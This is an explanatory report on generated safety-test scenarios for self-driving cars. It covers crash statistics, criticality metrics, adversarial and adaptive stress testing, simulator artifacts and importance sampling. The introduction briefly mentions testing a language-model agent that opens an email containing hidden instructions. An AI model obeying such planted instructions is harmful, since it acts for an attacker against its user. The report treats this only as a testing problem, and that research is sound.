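# Telling rare but possible events from impossible ones in generated AI safety tests

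## Why rare test scenarios are generated, and how they go wrong

Evaluators of self-driving cars, robots and language-model agents (language models that operate software tools on a user's behalf) want to know how these systems behave in dangerous situations before those situations occur in real use. Because such situations are rare, evaluators now use generative models to invent them. Examples include a car that cuts in without warning, a person who steps in front of a robot arm, and an office agent that opens an email containing hidden instructions. Some of the invented situations could never happen, and a failure in one of those is poor evidence about the system's safety. Records of real events are not enough to distinguish impossible situations from rare ones, because they contain few very rare events and no impossible ones.

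The *tested system* is the AI whose safety the evaluators want to establish; driving papers call it the ego vehicle. A *scenario* is a starting situation plus what everything around the tested system does over time, and a *simulator* is the software that computes what happens when the tested system acts in that scenario. A *tail event* is a very improbable event that can happen in the real world. An *artifact* is a feature of a generated scenario that comes from the generator or simulator and could not occur in reality.

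### Why evaluators cannot wait for rare events

Driving has the best statistics on the problem. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves on the road. Their benchmark was the human record: in the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile, the probability of n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that the rate is no higher than F, the car must therefore drive

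n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without a death. With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and C = 95%, n comes to 275 million miles. A single death along the way raises the requirement.

Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths counted. A 95% confidence interval within 20% of the true rate requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which corresponds to 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing it. All these distances are shorter for injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths.

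| What the miles are to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one (no failures on the way) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

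In 2016, test fleets could not feasibly drive the distances needed to assess death rates. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, and 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation.

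The fleets have since grown a great deal. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported in late October that the total had passed 300 million, and *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) put the growth at 50 million miles a quarter. Tesla is far behind. On 2 December it announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* noted that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised driving.

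So Waymo has now driven enough miles for the injury comparison in the table. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result on deaths, and at a steady 50 million miles a quarter, its fleet would need more than forty years to reach 8.8 billion miles. The injury comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways, where cars travel fastest.

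Even if a fleet had driven enough miles, its crash rate would describe only past driving. Waymo pools miles from successive software releases because a smaller sample for each would weaken the statistics. An evaluator, however, has to judge the next release before it carries any passengers. A crash rate is also an average, so it doesn't show how the car would handle a particular cut-in that the fleet has not yet encountered.

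In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng named this difficulty and described it mathematically. They argue that it arises because dangerous events are rare and take a great many variables to describe, such as weather, road layout and the habits of each road user. As a result, nearly all the available data carry almost no information about these events. People in the industry usually speak of a "long tail" of odd events, but Liu and Feng argue that the shape of the distribution matters little.

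A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of data, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Suppose that only a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the data is safety-critical. Liu and Feng's theorem assumes that the ordinary data contribute nothing to this estimate on average, and that the size of a single contribution does not depend on whether the data point is critical. The variance of the estimate is then at least 10ʳ times what it would be if the ordinary data were left out. For an event that occurs in one sample in a million, that is a factor of a million. Liu and Feng offer both assumptions as simplifications, so the factor is only a guide to the scale of the problem. Even so, every improvement in safety makes the remaining failures rarer, and so harder to learn from. In a longer first version of the article, Liu and Feng (2022) add that a driving system needs to learn from near misses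 as well as crashes.

### What generators add, and the faults they bring

A simulator lets developers test a rare event without waiting for it to happen on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway, which is very hard to test on a real road. The company puts its simulated driving at tens of billions of miles. Experts can write the scenarios by hand, algorithms can search for them, and programs can extract them from recorded traffic. Increasingly, scenarios come from generative models, which learn the patterns in their training data and make new examples that resemble the data without copying it. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies of this approach. The models include language models and diffusion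 models, which turn random noise into an image or other content step by step.

Song and colleagues describe the central difficulty as obtaining scenarios that are both realistic and critical, meaning hard on the tested system. These demands conflict because most realistic traffic is harmless. Song and colleagues also list poor performance on cases underrepresented in the training data as a common weakness. The curse of rarity thus affects the evaluator too, since a generator trained on ordinary driving has the least data on the cases the evaluator needs. The scenarios it generates can go wrong in three ways.

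Some generated scenarios are physically impossible. For example, two cars may overlap, a cyclist may jump several metres from one moment to the next, or a van may turn more sharply than its tyres allow. A simulator that only moves road users along the paths it receives, without computing the forces on them, will run such a scenario like any other.

Other generated scenarios obey physics but contain road users who behave as no real person would. The simulator may be as much the cause as the generator. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators typically move the surrounding traffic by simple rules or by replaying recorded paths, and that neither method captures how drivers respond to one another. In *log replay*, a road user repeats a recorded path and reacts to nothing;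 Waymo describes such traffic as "completely indifferent to your actions". Suppose the tested car brakes earlier than the car in the recording did. The replayed car behind it keeps its recorded speed and hits it, whereas a real driver would probably have slowed down. The collision is an artifact of the simulation, even though the rear car's movements were recorded on a real road.

It is harder to rule out a scenario by how its drivers behave than by physics. People do fall asleep at the wheel or enter a motorway by the exit ramp, so how far we can trust a claim that nobody drives in a certain way depends on how many miles of driving someone has observed.

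A scenario may also be suspect because no driver could have avoided the crash. Many evaluators count this as a fault because a scenario in which every driver would crash can't show that one driver is better than another at avoiding collisions. Others object that unavoidable crashes do occur. For example, a car waiting at a red light with traffic on all sides can't avoid a lorry that hits it from behind. There is also some evidence from real crashes. Waymo tested its driving system in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it took the role of the road user who had started the conflict, and 82% when it took the role of the one who had to respond. The other 18% are based on crashes that really happened, so it would be odd to dismiss them as artifacts, although one system's failure doesn't show whether a better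 driver could have avoided them.

### A cut-in in three versions

This report uses one example to compare the methods. The tested car drives along a motorway at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour. Another car, at 20 metres per second, moves into the lane in front of it. The gap is the distance between the two cars when the lane change ends.

| Version | Duration of the lane change | Gap afterwards | What an evaluator would ask |
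|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 20 m | Does the tested car brake in time? |
| B | 2 seconds | 5 m | Could any car brake in time? |
| C | 0.5 seconds | 20 m | Can a car change lanes that fast, and does anyone do it? |

Version A is familiar aggressive driving, and few people would object to it as a test. Version B is doubtful because the tested car may be unable to avoid a crash, and version C because the other car may move sideways more sharply than tyres allow. Yet the same generator could produce all three, and a crash in any of them would look much the same in a table of results.

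An evaluator who accepts an artifact as a real failure gets a false alarm. Engineers then spend time on a failure that no passenger will experience, and the repair may do harm, because a car that has learned to brake for impossible lane changes will brake too often for ordinary ones. Artifacts can also make a system look safer than it is, for example when the simulated drivers always make room for the tested car. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can mislead developers in either direction.

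Rejecting a tail event is worse in another way, because it leaves a real danger untested. This mistake is also harder to notice. An engineer may review the replay of a false alarm and see that the other car slid sideways in a way a real car can't, but a deleted scenario leaves nothing to review until the event happens on a road. A stricter filter reduces false alarms, but unless it separates the two kinds of scenario perfectly, it will also delete more tail events.

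### Four answers to what makes a test fair

Researchers have proposed four standards for deciding which generated scenarios deserve attention.

- The best scenario is the one that brings the tested system closest to an accident.
- A scenario should count in proportion to its probability in real traffic, even if evaluators draw the rare ones more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards.
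- A scenario is fair only if some physically possible action of the tested system would have prevented the collision.
- A scenario is credible if a model trained on recordings of real behaviour could produce it.

The cut-in example shows how they differ. Someone looking for the most dangerous scenario will prefer B to A, while someone who requires the crash to be avoidable will discard B if braking cannot prevent it. A danger score that uses only the gap and the speeds after the lane change cannot distinguish C from A, because these are the same in both. A model of real traffic may well distinguish them, because drivers in the recordings do not change lanes in half a second. But the model would also give a low probability to a manoeuvre that real drivers perform once in a hundred million miles, and it is unclear whether the probability alone can show which of the two is impossible.

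If it cannot, evaluators need separate checks of realism, and they need to know which of those checks are reliable. They also need evidence from outside the simulator about whether the failures they find in it happen on real roads. Language-model agents add another difficulty because their scenarios consist of emails, files and web pages, and no physical limit like tyre grip determines when an email becomes impossible.

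## The case for searching for the most dangerous scenarios

Many evaluators look for danger directly. In an *adversarial search*, a program changes a scenario again and again and keeps the changes that bring the tested system closer to an accident. Ding, Xu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, write the aim as an optimisation problem:

maximise E[g(F, x)] over θ, for scenarios x from the generator p_θ

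Here θ stands for the generator's adjustable settings, F is the tested system, and g measures the risk when F drives in scenario x. The search looks for the settings that maximize the average risk. The formula has no term for how often x happens on real roads.

An evaluator can defend that omission because a test exists to find failures. Engineers learn from a crash in simulation that some sequence of events, however unusual, makes the system fail. They can replay the run, trace the fault and repair it without a statistical model of traffic. Not needing the model is an advantage, because an evaluator who uses one to discard improbable scenarios at the start may also discard rare but possible ones. If the search keeps everything, evaluators can set aside the implausible cases afterwards and return to them when they have a better way to check plausibility.

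Even an impossible scenario may reveal a real fault. Suppose the tested car crashes in version C of the cut-in, the half-second lane change, because its software takes a second to register a vehicle entering its lane. No real car changes lanes in half a second, but the same delay would leave the tested car one second less to brake in version A.

### Measuring how close a situation is to an accident

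Nearly all of a search's early attempts end without a crash, so scoring only crashes would give those attempts the same score and leave the search with little to guide it. The search needs a *criticality metric*, a number that measures how close a situation is to an accident. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) compares 43 of these metrics and examines which uses each one suits.

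The best known is *time to collision*, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. For a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f, a distance d apart,

TTC = d / (v_r − v_f), if v_r is greater than v_f

and otherwise it is infinite. The formula assumes that both cars keep their speed and course. In the cut-in the closing speed is 30 − 20 = 10 metres per second, so the time to collision at the end of the lane change is 2 seconds in version A, 0.5 seconds in version B and 2 seconds in version C.

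Westhofen and colleagues find that time to collision works well when one car follows another but badly at junctions. A prediction that holds both speeds constant will rarely put two cars on crossing paths in the same spot at the same moment. If it doesn't, the time to collision is infinite, even if the cars are about to miss each other by a metre.

*Post-encroachment time* suits junctions better. It is the time between the moment one road user leaves the patch of road where their paths cross and the moment the other enters it:

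PET = t_entry(second) − t_exit(first)

If a turning car clears the patch at 4.0 seconds and an oncoming car enters it at 4.8 seconds, the value is 0.8 seconds. The measure requires no prediction, but evaluators can calculate it only after both road users have passed. It also does not account for speed, so 0.8 seconds counts the same at walking pace as at 100 kilometres per hour.

*Required deceleration* is how hard the rear car must brake to avoid the front one. If the front car holds its speed,

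a_req = (v_r − v_f)² / 2d

Required deceleration can distinguish situations that have the same time to collision. A gap of 2 metres closing at 1 metre per second and a gap of 60 metres closing at 30 metres per second both give a time to collision of 2 seconds, but the required decelerations are 0.25 and 7.5 metres per second squared. Dividing the required deceleration by the hardest braking the car can manage gives the *brake threat number*. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. The simple formula leaves out the car's reaction time, so it somewhat underestimates the braking needed.

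*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) replaces the prediction of constant speed with a worst case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They assume that the front car may brake at any rate up to a_max,brake. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, may accelerate at up to a_max,accel during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least a_min,brake until it stops. The smallest safe distance is

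d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the braking distance of the front car. Comparing stopping distances is enough because, in this worst case, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

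The result depends heavily on the assumed values, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, and braking of at least 6 for the rear car and at most 8 for the front car, the safe distance in the cut-in is about 70 metres. It would rise to 95 metres if the front car could stop instantly. Westhofen and colleagues note that RSS misses some effects of slopes, road surfaces and errors in perception.

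| Version | Time to collision | Required deceleration | Brake threat number, if the car can brake at 8 m/s² | Gap shorter than the RSS distance of 70 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2-second lane change, 20 m gap) | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.31 | Yes |
| B (2-second lane change, 5 m gap) | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² | 1.25 | Yes |
| C (0.5-second lane change, 20 m gap) | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.31 | Yes |

Versions A and C receive the same score in every column. Yet a car needs a sideways acceleration of at least 56 metres per second squared to move 3.5 metres sideways in half a second and end up driving straight, and tyres on a dry road provide roughly 8 to 10. None of the formulas includes the duration of the lane change. The older metrics come from research on conflicts that had already happened in real traffic, so the researchers had no reason to check whether a situation was physically possible.

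### How a search proceeds

For the cut-in, a simple search might run as follows.

1. The evaluator chooses which parameters the program may change and how far, for example a gap of 2 to 50 metres and a lane change lasting 0.5 to 6 seconds.
2. The simulator runs the scenario with the tested car in it, and the program calculates a reward. One option is to give a higher reward the lower the time to collision falls at any moment of the run.
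3. An optimiser uses the rewards so far to pick the next values. It may breed new scenarios from the best old ones, follow the slope of the reward, or learn a policy by trial and error.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps until it finds a crash or has used up its budget of simulations.

A smaller gap lowers the time to collision, and a faster lane change gives the tested car less warning. The optimiser will therefore tend towards a 2-metre gap and a half-second lane change, the smallest values the evaluator allows, where the scenario is least realistic.

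The choice of metric also determines which failures a search can find. Westhofen and colleagues work through an unprotected left turn, in which one car turns across the path of another. Their procedure samples two parameters evenly, simulates each combination, fits a statistical model that predicts criticality from the parameters, and runs an optimiser on that model. They discard time to collision and related metrics because these would be infinite for much of the manoeuvre. They also discard the RSS test, which only classifies a situation as dangerous or not, because an optimiser has to rank dangerous situations by severity. They keep required acceleration, the brake threat number and post-encroachment time. Much of this selection relies on expert judgement, because they found no empirical studies of how well many of the metrics work.

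### Looking for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* is a form of adversarial search that also takes probability into account. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

The states s describe the simulated world at each step, the actions a are what the search controls, such as a pedestrian's movements, and E is the set of failures. The search looks for the most probable path that ends in a failure. The optimiser usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward.

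A step that ends in a failure earns a reward of zero, the best possible score. If time runs out without a failure, the program receives a large penalty, which may grow with the remaining distance between the car and the pedestrian so that near misses score better than wide ones. At every other step, the reward is proportional to the logarithm of the action's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward ranks the paths that end in failure by probability. The penalty is large enough that even a very improbable failure scores better than no failure.

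Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer give two reasons to search for the most likely failure. It may reveal a fault that engineers can fix, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. But the bound applies to each failure path separately, and many less likely paths can still add up to a larger risk. The method also needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and the optimiser may return a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

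Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the method on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. Each run ended with a collision or after a fixed number of steps. For the optimiser, they compared deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches further. They built the car to ignore any pedestrian who was not yet on the road, so that it had a known weakness.

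| Starting position | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, reinforcement learning | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the near lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from it | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 | Pedestrian |

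A reward nearer zero means a more likely path to the collision, so reinforcement learning found more likely failures in all three set-ups. The step counts for tree search cover 100 runs, which Koren and colleagues considered necessary for a reliable result.

The most likely failure was also the useful one. In the second set-up, the pedestrian walked almost straight ahead at an ordinary pace, and the car hit them because it began to respond only when they stepped off the kerb. The designer could fix this by making the car monitor the area beyond the edge of the road. In the other two set-ups, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that these collisions didn't show the designer what to improve. They blame their definition of failure, which included every collision, and propose counting only those for which the car is responsible. That would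 require a formal model of responsibility, and they suggest RSS as a candidate. Even this small experiment therefore contradicts the claim that designers can learn something from any failure.

The experiment also shows how much depends on the likelihood term. Koren and colleagues did not use the log-probability itself. They used −log(1 + M), where M, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an action lies from the average one in units of its usual spread. Their pedestrian model is a normal distribution, for which the log-probability falls in proportion to M²/2. The two penalties can rank the same paths in opposite orders:

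| Pedestrian's movements | Penalty used, log(1 + M) | Penalty from the log-probability, M²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps with M = 1 | 6.9 | 5 |
| One step with M = 10, the others average | 2.4 | 50 |

The penalty in the experiment is smaller for a single violent lunge than for ten slight swerves, although the lunge is vastly less probable under the pedestrian model. The model is also crude, because the researchers chose its spreads by hand and its pedestrians do not react to an approaching car.

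Where the models are good, engineers have found the method useful. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports its use on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. The validation team searched encounters involving two or three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions. They also looked for cases where ACAS X and the system it was to replace produced different outcomes, and passed the results of both searches to the developers.

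### When a search exploits the simulator

An optimiser will use any behaviour the simulator permits if it raises the reward. If the software lets a car accelerate as fast as a rocket, and this increases the reward, a good optimiser will eventually make the car do so. Random sampling would produce such an artifact only occasionally, whereas a search returns to it because the reward is higher.

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of an attacking car on a simulated motorway based on recordings from US Route 101. The baseline version earned a reward for closing in on the tested car and a bonus for hitting it, and lost points for hitting any other vehicle. The second version earned an additional reward for behaving like a model of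 human driving trained on the recordings. Each version drove in 2,000 simulations, with no limits on its actions.

| | Ordinary simulated driving | Baseline attacker | Attacker with human-driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the tested car | – | 62.84% | 42.17% |
| Strongest acceleration | 2.08 m/s² | 10.58 m/s² | 6.25 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | 3.09 m/s² | 6.69 m/s² | 4.94 m/s² |
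| Largest steering angle | 0.73 radians (42°) | 3.38 radians (194°) | 1.64 radians (94°) |

The baseline attacker accelerated faster than an object in free fall. If the steering figures are front-wheel angles, as is common in simple vehicle models, it also turned its front wheels by more than 180 degrees. The human-driving reward reduced the excess, but on that reading the wheels still turned by 94 degrees, which no ordinary car can do.

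Hao and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the collisions into ten types, based on the distances, speeds and steering of the two cars relative to each other. They call three of the types counter-intuitive: impacts from behind at extremely high speed, T-shaped collisions, and collisions in which two cars meet rear to rear. The baseline attacker produced more of these, while all the collisions from the second attacker fell into types that the researchers consider natural. These labels are the researchers' judgment, and a counter-intuitive collision need not be impossible. T-shaped collisions happen at real crossroads, though they are harder to explain on a motorway where everyone travels in the same direction. The acceleration and steering figures are stronger evidence of artifacts because they do not depend on a judgment about which crashes are natural.

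The baseline attacker's collision rate is almost 21 percentage points higher, so ranking generators by collision rate alone would put it first, even though it produces more artifacts.

Limits on acceleration and steering would prevent the crudest exploits, but an optimiser can still find subtler ones in the simple driver models that Rahmani and colleagues criticise. If a simulated driver never slows down for a car drifting out of its lane, the optimiser can exploit this to cause a crash while every vehicle stays within its physical limits.

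This problem grows as the tested system improves. Suppose a search could reach 100 crashes due to real faults in the car and 100 due to faults in the simulator. If engineers repair 99 of the car's faults but none of the simulator's, crashes caused by the simulator rise from half of the possible findings to 99%. A search that finds many useful failures in a weak driving program can therefore find mostly simulator faults when applied to a good one.

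### A search that starts from traffic rules

Some recent systems try to make dangerous scenarios plausible from the start. Liu, Guo and colleagues presented one, ScenGE, in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It uses a language model to invent the threat and an optimiser to make it worse.

In the first stage, the language model receives a description of a harmless scene, such as a car crossing a junction, and relevant entries from a library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that commonly precede real crashes. It uses these to invent one road user who breaks the rules in a believable way, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked lorry. The software then turns the description into a program for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

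The second stage adds ten background vehicles and picks the four whose movements matter most to the tested car and the attacker. An optimiser adjusts 60% of each one's path in small steps. Its objective rewards paths that crowd the tested car or block its view of the attacker, and penalises abrupt changes of motion. After each step, the program moves the path back into the range it treats as feasible.

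Liu and colleagues generated 800 scenarios with ScenGE and 800 with each of five other generators, then ran three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning through all of them. The programs crashed in 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios, compared with an average of 50.0% for the other five generators. Liu and colleagues call the difference of 31.96 percentage points a gain in "more severe collision cases", but it measures how often the cars crashed, not how hard they hit. ScenGE's crash rate was 6.9 points higher than that of ChatScene, the best of the other five, which also uses a language model.

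Making scenarios less realistic did not always make them more dangerous. When the researchers removed the penalty for abrupt motion, the paths became visibly unstable and the collision rate fell slightly, to 80.2%. Adjusting six background vehicles instead of four lowered it to 78.1%, perhaps because the tested cars slowed down in response to so much odd behaviour.

There is also evidence from outside the simulator. Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of the scenarios and gave them an average plausibility rating of 4.77 out of 5. The team also re-created two scenarios with a real vehicle on a closed road, running each 15 times at reduced speed. The vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle in 73.3% of runs, and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 60%. So at least these two scenarios are physically possible and hard for a real vehicle.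 But the researchers chose which scenarios to re-create, so we can't tell from these results how many of the others are sound. In the simulator, the adjusted background vehicles also follow scripted paths, which can produce the same artifacts as log replay when the tested car does something unexpected.

The failures found by searching helped improve a driving program. Liu and colleagues trained one of the three driving programs on ScenGE's scenarios, then tested it on routes it had not encountered, where it crashed in 3.1% of the scenes. Programs trained on scenarios from the other generators crashed in 4.3% to 21.6%. This is good evidence that dangerous scenarios are worth collecting, even before anyone knows how often they occur.

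### Filtering the results afterwards

The case for adversarial search depends on removing implausible scenarios later. *Challenger*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, describes a system that automates part of this removal. The system proposes paths for an attacking car, scores them over several rounds, and favours those that come close to the tested car without touching it. Finally, it discards the whole scene if the attacker hits anything or if the tested car could not have safely followed its path from the original recording.

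Such a filter can work only on what the search returns. In the cut-in example, the optimiser drifted towards a tiny gap and a half-second lane change. If an evaluator runs that search a thousand times and then deletes every impossible lane change, very little may remain, and the evaluator will have used up the budget for finding realistic failures. The practical remedy is to build limits into the search. Challenger does this by running every proposed path through a model of how a car moves before scoring it, and ScenGE does it by penalising abrupt motion. But then the evaluator must decide what is realistic before the search begins, a decision that defenders of pure search hoped to postpone.

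A filter also cannot turn the number of crashes into a measure of risk. In the ScenGE comparison, the same three driving programs crashed in 40% of the scenarios from one generator and in 82% of ScenGE's own. Both percentages depend on how intensively each generator searched for crashes. To learn how often a car would crash in traffic, an evaluator also has to know how often each scenario in which it fails occurs there.

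## The case for weighting scenarios by their real-world probability

Evaluators can work out a crash rate for real traffic only if every test scenario keeps its real-world probability. Ding Zhao and others at the University of Michigan built a method called *accelerated evaluation* on this principle, and researchers including John Duchi, Shuo Feng and Henry Liu have since extended it. In their view, a failure matters in proportion to how often it would happen. A driving program that fails in one common kind of cut-in may be more dangerous than one that fails in fifty kinds that almost never occur, even though an adversarial search would find more failures in the second program.

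*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) objects that worst-case search gives too little information about real risk and may be unfair for comparing two designs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) adds that engineers who have found many failures need to know which to repair first, and can rank them by probability.

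O'Kelly and colleagues also want to avoid arguments about blame. Suppose a car drives through a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry approaching from behind. Whether that was correct depends on how much danger the car caused to others, and the researchers doubt that anyone could write a definition of correct driving that covers all such exceptions. An evaluator who counts every crash in proportion to its probability doesn't need such a definition.

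### From a plain average to a weighted one

The calculation starts from a *traffic model*, a probability distribution over road users' behaviour that researchers fit to recorded driving. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x under this model, and let I(x) be 1 if the tested system crashes in x and 0 if it does not. The crash probability μ is the average of I(x) over scenarios drawn from p. The plain estimate, also called the Monte Carlo estimate, draws n scenarios from the traffic model, runs them all and takes the fraction that end in a crash:

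μ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ), with xᵢ drawn from p

The variance of this estimate is μ(1 − μ)/n. Half the width of the confidence interval, as a fraction of μ, is therefore z√((1 − μ)/(μn)), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To keep that fraction below a chosen margin β, the evaluator needs

n ≥ (z/β)² × (1 − μ)/μ

The last factor grows without limit as crashes become rarer. If the tested car crashes in one cut-in per million and the margin is 20%, n is about 96 million runs, because the evaluator has to see about 96 crashes and each takes a million runs on average. Kalra and Paddock's calculation for real roads similarly required about 96 deaths.

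*Importance sampling* draws the rare cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. The scenarios come from a test generator with its own distribution q. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the crash probability unchanged:

μ = Σ I(x) p(x) = Σ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x)

The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the scenario's *weight*. A weight of 0.01 means that the generator produces the scenario a hundred times as often as traffic does, so a crash in it should count for a hundredth of a crash. The weighted estimate is

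μ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with xᵢ drawn from q

On average it equals μ, provided that the generator can produce every crash that has a positive probability under the traffic model. The number of runs it needs is

n ≥ (z/β)² × (E_q[I(x) w(x)²]/μ² − 1)

where E_q is the average over the generator's scenarios.

Suppose a generator makes the car crash in 10% of runs, and each crash has a weight of 0.00001. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, as before. The average of I(x)w(x)² is 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻¹¹, and dividing by μ² = 10⁻¹² gives 10. So n is 96 × (10 − 1), or about 860 runs. The evaluator still sees about 86 crashes, but each now takes ten runs on average instead of a million.

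The example is favourable because all the weights are equal. If they vary, a few heavily weighted crashes dominate the result because the formula squares the weights, and n rises. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) stress in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that a generator with more crashes can therefore give a worse estimate than plain sampling.

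### Approaching the ideal generator

In theory there is a perfect generator. It produces only crashes, each in proportion to its probability in traffic:

q*(x) = I(x) p(x)/μ

Every weight is then p(x)/q*(x) = μ, and a single run gives the exact answer. But the formula contains μ, the number the evaluator is trying to find.

The *cross-entropy method* finds a usable approximation. The evaluator picks a family of distributions q_θ with adjustable settings θ, and looks for the member closest to q*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q*(x)/q_θ(x)) over scenarios drawn from q*. Only the part with q_θ depends on the settings, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

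Σ I(x) p(x) log q_θ(x)

The unknown μ drops out because it only multiplies the whole expression by a constant. The evaluator can estimate this sum from the current generator's runs by counting each crash according to its weight. In practice, the evaluator fits a new generator each round to the crashes from the previous round.

At first there may be no crashes to fit the generator to, so the usual solution is to start with an easier target, such as the most dangerous tenth of the runs, and tighten it each round. Suppose one number describes how dangerous a cut-in is, it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 in real traffic, and the tested car crashes whenever it exceeds 13.8. The probability of a crash is then e⁻¹³·⁸, about one in a million. If the generator is also an exponential distribution, its mean is the only parameter to set, and the best new mean is the weighted average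 of the dangerous values found so far.

| Round | Generator's mean | Where the most dangerous tenth begins | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 19.8, which is past the crash point, so 13.8 applies | 14.8 |

With a mean of 14.8, the generator causes a crash in 39% of runs, and reaching a 20% margin takes about 1,800 runs. Crashes are four times as common as in the first example, but twice as many runs are needed because the weights are now unequal.

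### How artifacts and omissions distort the total

Weighting would keep artifacts from affecting the estimate if the traffic model were perfect. An impossible scenario would have a probability, and therefore a weight, of zero, so a crash in it would add nothing. But a fitted model assigns some probability to behaviour that nobody has recorded, and some of that behaviour is impossible. Suppose a test of 1,000 runs with the generator from the first example includes one crash in an impossible scenario, and the traffic model is wrong about its probability.

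| Outcome | Runs | Weight of each | Added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 899 | – | 0 |
| Possible crash | 100 | 0.00001 | 1 in a million |
| Impossible crash | 1 | 0.001 (should be 0) | 1 in a million |

The single artifact has doubled the estimate. An evaluator who sorts the crashes by weight will probably notice it, because it supplies half of the total. But a hundred impossible crashes with a weight of 0.00001 each would also double the estimate, and none of them would stand out. If the artifact appears during a cross-entropy search, it also affects the next generator, which is fitted to the crashes according to their weight. The artifact has as much influence on that fit as the hundred possible crashes together, so the next round will contain more crashes like it.

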